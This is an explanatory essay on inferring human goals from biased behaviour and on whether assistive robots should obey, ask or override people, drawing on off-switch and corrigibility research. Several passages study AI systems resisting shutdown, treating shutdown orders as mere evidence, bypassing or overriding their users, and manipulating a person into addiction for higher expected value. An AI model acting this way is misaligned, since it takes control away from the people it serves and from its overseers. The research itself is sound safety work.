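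Even a detailed and correct account of a woman's goals and biases has an alternative that makes the same predictions. The alternative reverses all her goals and has the planner reverse them back before using them. It is barely longer, so a robot that relies on simplicity to choose between the two accounts can't tell what she wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct account of a person's decisions is longer than the three degenerate ones. A correct account has to record how far each decision departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's biases would need such figures for that particular person.

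To separate a person's mistakes from her preferences, a robot would need to rely on choices that her behaviour doesn't settle. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to some classic decision puzzles are rational. Two observers with complete records of a person's behaviour could therefore divide it differently into goals and mistakes, so a description of either division has to include something about the observer.

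If the conjecture is right, favouring simpler accounts makes the correct one less likely to be chosen. The standard method halves an account's probability for each extra bit in its description. If the correct account is 20 bits longer than a degenerate one, it starts out about a million times less likely, and no observed behaviour can make up the difference.

But the main result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the correct account is as short as any other, it only ties with the degenerate ones and with its own mirror image. The result does depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct account is a single character. But a designer would already have to know which account is correct to choose that language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

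### Normative assumptions

The robot needs a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply this belief, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. One example is the assumption that β is positive, which means that people choose what is good for them more often than what is bad for them.

That assumption rules out the second explanation of the smoker's behaviour, but it also leads a robot to infer that she wants to smoke. If a designer instead assumes that people seldom regret getting what they want, her regret after each cigarette is evidence that smoking is a mistake. Robots built on these two assumptions could predict her behaviour equally well for years and still differ in whether they fetch the cigarettes.

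All learning needs starting assumptions, and evidence usually corrects bad ones. Someone who wrongly believes that a coin is fair will change her mind after enough tosses. But a wrong normative assumption can persist no matter how much behaviour the robot observes, because the rival explanations always predict the same behaviour.

Nobody believes the smoker is perfectly irrational, and one or two mild assumptions would rule out such absurd explanations. But those assumptions would not settle cases like the donut lunches, where both explanations are sensible.

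A robot that can influence people may also misread the behaviour it causes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system might show someone manipulative advertisements and then conclude from her purchases that she really likes the products. Her behaviour is consistent with that conclusion, but also with the advertisements having pushed her away from what she wants.

A robot may have a reason to manipulate a person even when it thinks she probably doesn't truly want what it leads her to choose. Suppose ordinary help is worth 10 to her, but the robot could instead get her hooked on a game that it can supply endlessly. That would be worth 1,000 if she truly wants the game and 5 if she doesn't. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that she does, the expected value of getting her hooked is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95. This is more than 10, so the robot gets her hooked. Armstrong and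 Mindermann call this kind of result the "darker side" of the argument by Milli and colleagues against blind obedience. A robot that only maximises its estimate of a person's reward will take control from her whenever she is less than rational, and their model cannot yet represent her interest in making up her own mind.

### When the bias is known

Even a robot that has a correct model of how a person errs may be unable to separate the person's mistakes from their preferences. Skalse and Abate (2025) show this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They study people who discount the future hyperbolically, or in any other way that can make them reverse their own plans, and assume that the robot has an exact model of how the person discounts and chooses.

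In one example, a woman can buy a gym membership, which has a value of -1 to her. At the next step she can exercise, which has a value of -16, and one step later she enjoys a benefit worth 30. At any point before exercising, she can go home instead, which has a value of 0. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value.

At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so buying the membership looks better than going home. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. If she is naive, like Alice with the donuts, she buys the membership and never exercises. If she is sophisticated, like Beth, she doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate also describe a *resolute* person, who sticks to her original plan, and so buys the membership and uses it.

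Another naive woman might like owning a membership (worth 1 to her), mildly dislike exercise (−1) and get no benefit from it. At the start, buying and then going home is worth 1 to her. At the gym, exercising is worth −1. Both women see buying as better than going home by 1, and exercising as worse than going home by 1. They will therefore make the same choices with the same probabilities, even if their choices are noisy.

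Without discounting, the first woman would gain 13 from the whole plan, while the second does best to buy the card and stay on the sofa. A robot that gets both women to exercise makes the first much better off and the second worse off, and their behaviour in this setting doesn't show which woman is which.

Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where tasks eventually end, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but calls for a different best policy once the robot plans with a different discount rule. This holds if the robot's rule weighs the next step differently from the person's. An assistive robot will often have reason to use a different rule, since it is meant to correct the person's impatience.

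Unlike the first theorem, this one concerns behaviour in a single environment, so changing the environment can help. The robot could ask each woman today whether she wants to commit to a session tomorrow. Committing is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the first woman, so she would tend to sign up, and −1/2 to the second, so she would tend to refuse. Offering people a choice in advance can therefore reveal a goal that isn't clear from their behaviour in the moment, provided the robot is right about how they discount future costs and benefits.

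### What a wrong model costs

In practice, designers pick a model of human error and hope it is close enough. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured what happens when it isn't. They started from the *Bellman equation*, which describes how a perfect planner values each situation:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here s is the current situation and s′ is one that might follow. In the equation, a situation is worth as much as the best action in it. The planner values an action by adding the immediate reward r to the value of the next situation multiplied by a discount factor γ, and averaging over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities P. Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by changing one part of the equation at a time.

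| Part changed | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Chooses noisily instead of always taking the best action |
| The probabilities P | Misjudges how much control she has, or expects good or bad outcomes too often |
| The reward r | Feels large gains and losses less than proportionally, and may weigh losses more than gains |
| The sum of present and future reward | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
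| The discounting | Plans only a few steps ahead, or gives too little weight to later rewards |

Chan and colleagues then generated 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. A simulated person pursued one of 64 possible reward functions, and a robot watched up to 30 of her steps and calculated how likely each reward function was. They used simulations because a researcher can't assign biases to real people and has no independent record of their preferences to check the robot's answer against.

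The first finding was unexpected. When the robot had the correct model of a person's bias, it often learned more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true for at least one setting of every type of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses. The robot learned the most from a strong optimist.

A rational person may do the same thing for many different reasons. If she always picks the better of two drinks, her choices show which one she prefers but not by how much. If she is noisily rational with a known β of 1, she picks the better drink 62% of the time when the difference in value is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 2, so how often she errs shows how strong her preference is.

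The same thing happened in a driving simulation. A driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, however much she valued speed. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged there if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. There were four possible reward functions, so a guess would give the true one a probability of 25%. The robot typically still gave it 25% after watching the seven-step driver, but gave it about 50% after watching the three-step driver.

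This helps a robot only if it has the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had the robot treat every biased person as noisily rational, its estimates became much worse, sometimes worse than its beliefs before it had observed any behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off. The robot assumes she has seen both, and concludes that she values the small one about as much as the large one. Such mistakes do more harm when the robot is more confident in its conclusions.

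In many cases, though, it was enough for the robot to know the type of bias, even if it was wrong about the strength. A robot that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. It is uncertain how far this applies to real people, because they have several biases at once, some of them undiscovered.

### Small errors in the model

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a robot's estimate of the reward improves steadily as its model of the person improves. They proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

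Suppose actions lie on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a joystick. For any model and any record of behaviour, there could then be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true goals are very far from what the robot infers. The squared error can exceed half of its largest possible value.

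The construction relies on an odd coincidence. Suppose the robot records a joystick angle of 41.37 degrees, and people with one extreme goal have a habit of pushing to exactly that angle. The habit covers such a narrow range that it barely affects their overall behaviour, so a model that leaves it out is still nearly perfect. But the recorded action falls inside that range, and anyone who knew about the habit would see it as overwhelming evidence for the extreme goal. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the habit has to match the data exactly.

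The encouraging result rules out such coincidences. It requires that, as the reward function changes steadily in one direction, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate still more valuable to her should never make her switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model.

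The model's error here is the *KL divergence* between the person's actual behaviour and the model's predictions of it. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood of an action falls as the reward function moves away from the one that fits the action best. If c is small, behaviour gives little information about the reward and the bound is loose. Because the bound applies to the squared error in the reward, the model's error must fall to a quarter of its size to halve the guaranteed limit on the reward error.

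Hong and colleagues tested this in simple grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, using simulated players who had false beliefs about the environment, were short-sighted or were still learning. They also collected games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these games, then gradually shifted the robot's model of the player from a near-perfect player towards the imitated one. As the model improved, so did the robot's estimate of where the player was trying to land.

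The two papers are consistent. A model of noisy rationality can differ greatly from a person with a strong bias, and the bound then allows a large error. The bound gives little practical reassurance, for two reasons. First, Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Second, nobody can calculate the bound for a real person, because it depends on what the model would predict given her true goals, which are unknown. A robot can check whether its model predicts her behaviour, but a bad model with the wrong goals may predict it perfectly.

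They also measured the error in the reward function rather than the harm done. In some environments, a small misunderstanding of what a person wants causes a large loss.

### Options the person did not have

A choice shows a preference only among the options the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

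Mistaking what a person can't do for what they don't want to do matters a great deal for disabled people, because a designer may easily assume that they could have done something they can't. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The arm is hard to control, and even her best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. The robot has to decide whether she wants the coffee kept in the cup or spilled.

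We can work through the inference with the noisily rational model. The value of a movement is the fraction of coffee kept if she wants to keep it, and the fraction spilled if she wants to spill it. We set β to 5 and assume the robot initially assigns equal probability to the two goals.

| Movements the robot thinks she could make | Its conclusion after she spills 75% |
|---|---|
| Spill 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 92% sure that she wants to spill the coffee |
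| Spill 75% or 100% | 78% sure that she wants to keep it in the cup |
| Spill 75% only | 50%, so it has learned nothing |

She did the same thing each time. The robot in the first row concludes that she didn't much want to keep her coffee, because someone who did would have spilled less. That reasoning only works for a person who was able to spill less.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume a person has a large set of options, while Jonnavittula and Losey suggest assuming a small one. Freedman's group sorted the robot's errors about these options by whether the best option was really available to the person, and by how the robot's set overlapped with hers. They ran 24 trials of each kind of error in simulated grid worlds. When the best option was available to her and the robot only added options she lacked, the error slightly improved the robot's performance on average.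 This gain was exactly as large as the average harm when the robot left out options she had.

The robot made its worst kind of error when the best option was beyond the person's reach and the robot also overlooked some of her real options. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot included all her real options. If her choice was the worst on the robot's list, the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted. In one simulated example, a person picked the less bad of two routes through lava. The robot didn't know about the worse route and thought she could have taken shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that she liked lava and long routes.

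Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates a person's abilities becomes certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. The proof assumes that the person always picks the best movement they can make.

Despite their disagreement, both sets of results suggest that the robot should know about options worse than what the person did, because those show what she was trying to avoid. A long list of options is likely to include them. A short list of clumsier movements also includes them, and it leaves out better movements that she can't perform. The short list is therefore safer for someone whose body or controls limit her, while the long list is better for someone who could have taken the best option available.

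A robot can't learn which options a person had just by waiting for more demonstrations. Suppose a person can either tilt a cup or turn it upside down, and β is 5. Since she is trying not to turn it over, there is at most a 29% chance that she will do so even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot therefore generates its own alternatives by simulating what would have happened if she had made small random slips, given fewer commands, or held the joystick still for longer.

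The researchers tested the method with ten students, who used a simple joystick to guide a seven-jointed arm. They made each task impossible to do well. In one, moving the arm also tilted the cup. In another, they added random jolts while participants stacked a marker. The new method estimated the intended goal more accurately than standard inverse reinforcement learning, which learned to reproduce the spills. Participants also preferred the new method.

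The study imposed these limits in a laboratory and does not report any disabled participants. A person who has used the same joystick for ten years knows ways around its faults that a student doesn't. If she tilts a cup on purpose to pour a little out, a robot that treats the tilt as a mistake may hold the cup level and frustrate her.

### Learning biases from data

If a robot can learn people's biases, designers don't have to guess them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, show why this would help with the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. We can see that she underestimated the work, because people usually do. A robot that models her as noisily rational can't tell whether she underestimated the work, or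 overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A robot that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues joke that this robot could delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" uses a neural network to model how a person plans, and trains it on the behaviour of simulated people with various biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't determine both what a person wants and how she plans, so the paper adds assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough on its own, since someone who always pursues the opposite of her goals is consistent too. The paper therefore tries adding one of two others: that the person plans close to optimally, or that her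 goals are already known for some of the tasks.

- *The person is close to rational.* The network starts out near a rational planner and moves away only as far as the data require.
- *The robot already knows what she wants in some tasks.* It learns her biases from those tasks, then keeps the planner fixed while it infers her goals in the rest.

Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong biases for the person. But a neural network only approximates a planner, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit. A robot with an exact planner and a slightly wrong model of human rationality did better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, robots would need to combine learning with what people already know about human bias. Better networks could reduce the approximation errors, but robots would still need assumptions about human bias.

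It is more practical for an assistive robot to assume that it knows what someone wants in some tasks. A therapist could set a new wheelchair user some practice drives, and the robot could learn from them as in the first stage of Reddy and colleagues' method. This still assumes that the user is trying to do what the therapist asked, and that she will make the same kinds of errors in her own kitchen. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The robot also can't learn from her steering whether she tends to regret staying up late.

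### Speech and other evidence

One objection is that people can say what they want. The smoker says she wants to quit, so a robot that considers only her behaviour ignores the best evidence it has.

Speech helps, but the theorem still applies because speaking is also behaviour. A smoker who says she wants to quit may mean it and give in to cravings, or she may want to smoke and say what her doctor likes to hear. Both explanations fit what she says and does, so to choose between them, the robot needs to assume something about when people mean what they say.

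That is a much milder assumption than perfect rationality, and most people would accept some version of it, but the details are harder to settle. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. In an experiment they describe, some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A robot that relies on what a person says about herself has to decide which of her statements count, so its designer still has to make choices about reflection.

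A robot might also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent is playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may be in love with him, trust his confidence, and want to lose to him.

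If the card player were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether it calculated her odds from the cards or from her opponent's manner. But this works only if a variable called "probability of winning" actually represents that probability. Brain activity has no labels, so a scientist would need assumptions to decide which activity represents a belief and which represents a wish. In ordinary life, we would watch her play other hands, especially ones where she knew her opponent's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually show whether she had made a mistake or acted on a preference, because we already share so many assumptions about how people behave.

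### People's agreement about one another

People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. If the problem were as hopeless as the theorem suggests, we would expect those judgements to differ widely.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too. People see only behaviour, so if they reach the same conclusions, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. On this view, this agreement is evidence that workable normative assumptions exist and that a robot could use them. For example, researchers could show people many recorded decisions, ask which ones were mistakes, and train a robot to give the same answers.

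A robot that relied on agreement among human judges to identify mistakes would still assume that the judges are right. Judges can agree and still be wrong if they share a false assumption. Observers who have never used a powered wheelchair might all think a woman took a foolish route across a room, when she was avoiding a rug that catches her wheels. The method also can't classify a decision when the judges disagree, as people from different cultures sometimes do.

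However, agreement between people is stronger evidence here than it would be in physics. When other people reason much as a person does, their judgements are decent evidence of what she would endorse on reflection, although her own answer is better evidence once she knows the relevant facts.

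## When to obey, ask or override

A robot that suspects a mistake can carry out the person's decision, ask her about it, or override it. It has to choose while unsure what she wants, because her behaviour never fully reveals this. The standard model of this choice is the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised to study when a robot would let a person shut it down.

### The off-switch game

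The robot has one action in mind and moves first. It can do one of three things:

- *act* at once, which gives the person no chance to stop it
- *propose* the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off
- *switch itself off*

The action is worth U to her, and U may be negative. Switching off is worth 0. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot's objective is to get her the best outcome. The "off switch" can be any way of stopping the robot, including the word "no". *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the game covers any situation in which a machine can leave a decision to a person.

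For example, suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old letters. If its owner has finished with them, a clear table is worth 10 to her. If she wanted to keep them, the loss is worth -20. If she always answers correctly, she says yes exactly when U is positive, so proposing gives her all the benefit of the action and none of the harm. The robot never does worse by proposing, and it does strictly better if it is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. This holds even if it is almost sure the letters are rubbish, because waiting has no penalty in this game and might prevent a loss.

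Her answer is useful only because it depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth half as much as acting, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

A robot that is certain of U learns nothing from her answer. If it is certain that the action is good, and there is any chance that she will stop it, it does better to act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Their example of a toddler in a driverless car is close to this case, since the car is almost certain that it should drive safely to preschool and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

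Most cases lie between these extremes. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting over its best alternative is

gain = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(she reverses the robot's choice).

The slope is how much her chance of allowing the action rises when U rises by one unit. The last term is what the robot would lose if her reversals came at random. But the robot also gains, because her reversals depend on the action's value. This gain depends on uncertainty multiplied by slope, so it disappears when either is close to zero, as both are with the toddler.

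### How often the person may be wrong

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the letters are rubbish. If it throws them out at once, it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it waits, and its owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, it can expect

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e.

Waiting is better if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. The robot should therefore ask an owner who is wrong one time in ten, but not one who is wrong one time in four.

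If the robot finds more evidence and becomes 99% sure, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the limit on the owner's error rate e falls to about 2%. The robot no longer gains by asking the owner who is wrong one time in ten, even though she is as reliable as before.

| Chance that the letters are rubbish | Value of throwing them out at once | Waiting is best if her error rate is below |
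|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 33% |
| 70% | 1 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

In the first row, the robot's alternative to waiting is to leave the letters alone, which is worth 0.

Wängberg and colleagues derive a general version of this calculation that works for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. In particular, the person may be more likely to block a good action than to allow a bad one. At 90% confidence, the robot gains by waiting if

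2 × (share of bad actions she stops) > 9 × (share of good actions she stops).

Asking an owner who approves every proposal neither helps nor harms, because she never stops the robot. If a nervous owner refuses a third of the good proposals, those refusals reduce utility by 3 on average, while catching every bad action would add at most 2. The robot therefore has the strongest reason to bypass people who refuse too often.

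These probabilities are the robot's own estimates. If it assigns 99% probability to things that are true only 90% of the time, it will stop asking its owner, even when the answers would help.

### The price of a question

The original game assumes that asking the human has no downside, but people tire of questions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original game's main results depend on this assumption, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. If the owner never errs, asking about the letters is worth 2 when the robot is 90% sure and 0.2 when it is 99% sure. If the interruption subtracts 1 from that value, asking is worthwhile only at 90%.

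The same reasoning gives a rule for orders. Suppose she tells the robot to throw out the letters, but it has noticed one from her solicitor. It estimates a probability q that the order is a mistake. Carrying out a mistaken order costs 20, refusing a sound one costs 10, and asking costs 1. If she always answers correctly, the expected costs are

- 20q for obeying,
- 10 × (1 − q) for overriding,
- 1 for asking.

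The robot should obey if q is below 5%, ask if q is between 5% and 90%, and override if q is above 90%. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, asking has an expected loss of 2 + q and is best only when q is between about 11% and 73%.

When the stakes are smaller, there may be no range of probabilities in which the robot should ask. If bringing the wrong drink carries a penalty of 1.5 whichever way the robot errs, and asking carries a penalty of 1, the robot should never ask and should bring whichever drink is more likely to be right. A person may also care a great deal about having her orders respected, and the calculation can't determine how much. If refusing a sound order carries a penalty of 100 instead of 10, the robot should override only when it is more than 99% sure that the order is mistaken.

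Whether asking helps also depends on why the person might be wrong. Someone who misspoke will usually correct herself when the robot asks. The woman who asked for the wrong jar still thinks it holds sugar, so she will confidently answer yes to "Do you want the left jar?" The robot needs to tell her that the jar holds salt.

A designer who exaggerates a robot's uncertainty for safety, so that it asks more often, can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy indication of what a customer wants. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the quality of that evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait, but beyond a point it reduced the value to the customer, especially when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct.

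### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption and find that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, she wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, which suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

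| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", she has to average over the two kinds of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The pair's expected payoff is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code. She knows this policy, so she can infer from the question that the code is new, and she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to 1.75. The assistant now bypasses her half the time, although she never makes a mistake.

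The difficulty arises because the assistant's question gives her too little information. If the assistant could also say which kind of code it has, it could ask every time, she would run only code that suits her system, and the payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is among the best policies if the robot can report everything it has observed to the human, and that never deferring is among the best policies if the human can report everything she has observed to the robot.

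A robot can defer less when its communication with the person partly improves, or when the person has better information. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the robot always waits, but hardly ever waits once it can send one more message. In a variant of the file game with three versions of the system, the assistant always asks if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the best policy is to ask about only one of the two kinds of code. She can then infer from being asked which kind of code it is, and she knows enough about the version to use that information.

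Real people may infer nothing from the fact that a robot asked them a question. Giving such a person more information can lower the combined payoff for her and the robot, so a robot that chooses what she sees could have a reason to keep her less informed. These results apply to a single decision where asking carries no penalty, and nobody has shown how often such cases arise in homes.

### Fully updated deference

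As a robot keeps learning, it moves down the table of thresholds. This is reasonable if its model of the person is right, because it has less and less to learn from her answers. But if the model is wrong, the robot may stop listening to her while it is still mistaken. For example, after a year of orders, the robot that serves the bad sleeper will treat her objection to tea as another mistake.

Yudkowsky's version of this objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*, is aimed at much more powerful machines. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that makes office supplies. The AI has narrowed down what people want to red paperclips or yellow staples, which it considers equally likely, so a guess has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue their own goal with whatever skill they have.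 The AI does better by accepting the shutdown if they achieve more than half of what it could achieve if it knew the goal. With a million possible goals instead of two, a guess is nearly worthless and even very clumsy human efforts would be better, so there is reason to expect an uncertain machine to defer.

But the AI can also refuse to switch off, find out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make the ones they prefer. It estimates that this is better than guessing or shutting down. If people want neither, it won't find out, because every goal it considers involves making office supplies. The AI has a reason to resist shutdown even before it finishes learning, if it can foresee that it will later know enough to act alone.

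Stuart Russell disputed this in replies that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that a machine could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. He also pointed out that "carry on observing" is an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine should propose it and wait for an answer, as it would with any other action. If the machine's list of possible goals omits people's true goal but includes one that gives them 99.9% of the value, they will probably still be far better off than on their own.

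Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop asking before it is certain, once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile. It then acts on the average of the goals that remain possible. He expects that average to be far from what people value, for any learning rule that anyone can currently state. If someone did find a perfect rule, nobody would need to stop the machine, but it still wouldn't let people stop it.

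According to Astral Codex Ten, the two sides seem to disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests it could, since even a robot that starts with a wide range of possible goals can't learn from behaviour alone which choices are mistakes. Russell's point about near misses still matters for household robots, because a robot that is slightly wrong about what someone wants for breakfast does little harm. The harm depends on how wrong the model is and how much the robot can do before someone stops it.

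The essay *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) similarly argues that it may be acceptable for a robot to stop deferring to a person if it has learned their preferences perfectly, and that the danger comes from a misspecified model. It adds that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, but some are more fragile than others.

### A sign error

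*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how small the fault can be. In its example, a person's preference θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1 to her, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. One robot in ten has a plus sign in its code instead of a minus sign, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, which is more than the safe action in either case.

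The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and updates on her orders, as it should. But it prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing she tells it about θ changes what it does. Ordering it to shut down doesn't help either, because it treats the order as more evidence about θ. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, while the most she could ever gain is 2, so she would be better off without the robot.

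Carey argues that the guarantees for inferring robots, including the theorem that their advantage is never negative, assume that the robot's probabilities are right, but a shutdown command is meant for cases where those probabilities are wrong.

Carey's first remedy is to program the robot to shut down whenever she orders it to, without calculating whether to obey. She can then ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it begins the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. However, if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the command doesn't work, it will take that route, and her expected payoff is negative again. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because working robots would then shut down too. Carey also considers a reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down. This works if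 the robot loses a little by avoiding the switch, but fails if it gains even slightly.

He concludes that the switch should depend on as little of the robot's software as possible. A small module, simple enough to verify, should be able to override everything else, and the robot should have a slight incentive to keep it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes supplying such incentives by giving the agent five separate objectives: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, its task. Success at the task, however great, cannot make up for a failure of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent remains correctable in a single round of the partially observable game, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and have learned the objectives imperfectly.

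A robot like this also stops when a person is wrong to stop it. If stopping is safe, the person loses only the benefit of the action. But stopping could cause serious harm if the robot is a wheelchair halfway across a road, or the car with the toddler in it. Someone still has to decide who can use the switch, and when.

### When no action gets through

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that an ordinary inferring robot can be impossible to correct from the start, even if it has no bugs.

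In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person wants either the *double-side* shape, where both remaining blocks go at the side, or the *mixed* shape, where one goes at the side and one on top, in either order. She places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

Suppose she wants the double-side shape, so she puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that she is simply building, not signalling her goal. Someone who wanted the mixed shape would have started at the side half the time, so her move is only twice as likely if she wants the double-side shape as if she wants the mixed one. The robot's probability for the double-side shape therefore rises from b to 2b / (1 + b), or from 0.2 to one third, for example. The robot still considers the mixed shape more likely and puts its block on top. If she had started on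 top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the mixed shape and completed it at the side. Whenever b is below one third, she gets the mixed shape wherever she puts her first block, even if she never errs and the robot knows it.

The robot can solve this by treating her move as a message about which shape she wants. A person who wants the mixed shape and knows that the robot is watching would start on top, because that move is unambiguous and no worse for her. A block at the side must therefore mean that she wants the double-side shape. If both of them reason this way and she chooses perfectly, she can correct the robot whatever it believed at the start.

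This works only in games where a person can signal every goal without giving anything up, and where she chooses very reliably. By the paper's formulas, if the robot initially gave her shape a 20% probability, her β (a measure of this reliability) must be about 3 for one block to change its plan. At 1%, β must be about 270, because a person who wanted the mixed shape would then have only a very slight reason to start on top. The robot can also mistake a careless move for a signal, so someone who wants the mixed shape but starts at the side without thinking will get the double-side shape. The results come from calculations, so they don't show whether real users would adopt the convention.

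### Giving early orders the benefit of the doubt

A simpler safeguard is to keep the robot's starting beliefs from outweighing the person's orders. The best possible robot averages over every θ, taking into account how probable each was before she gave any orders. Milli and colleagues compare it with the *maximum-likelihood* robot from their simulations, which ignores those starting probabilities and uses the θ that best fits her orders.

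Suppose that market research gives odds of 19 to 1 that a new customer prefers tea, and that she orders correctly 80% of the time. She first orders coffee. Her order divides the odds by 4, to nearly 5 to 1 for tea, so the robot that averages brings tea. The maximum-likelihood robot brings coffee because it uses only her order.

Milli and colleagues' Theorem 4 generalises this for noisily rational people. The maximum-likelihood robot obeys a person's first order whenever some θ would make that order the best choice. The designer has to cap the size of the weights, since larger weights would otherwise always fit a single order slightly better. If any other inferring robot would obey the first order, this one will too. A robot that uses starting probabilities has no such guarantee. However, the maximum-likelihood robot ignores good information. If the market research is right, bringing tea to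 people who order coffee on their first morning would be correct more often than not.

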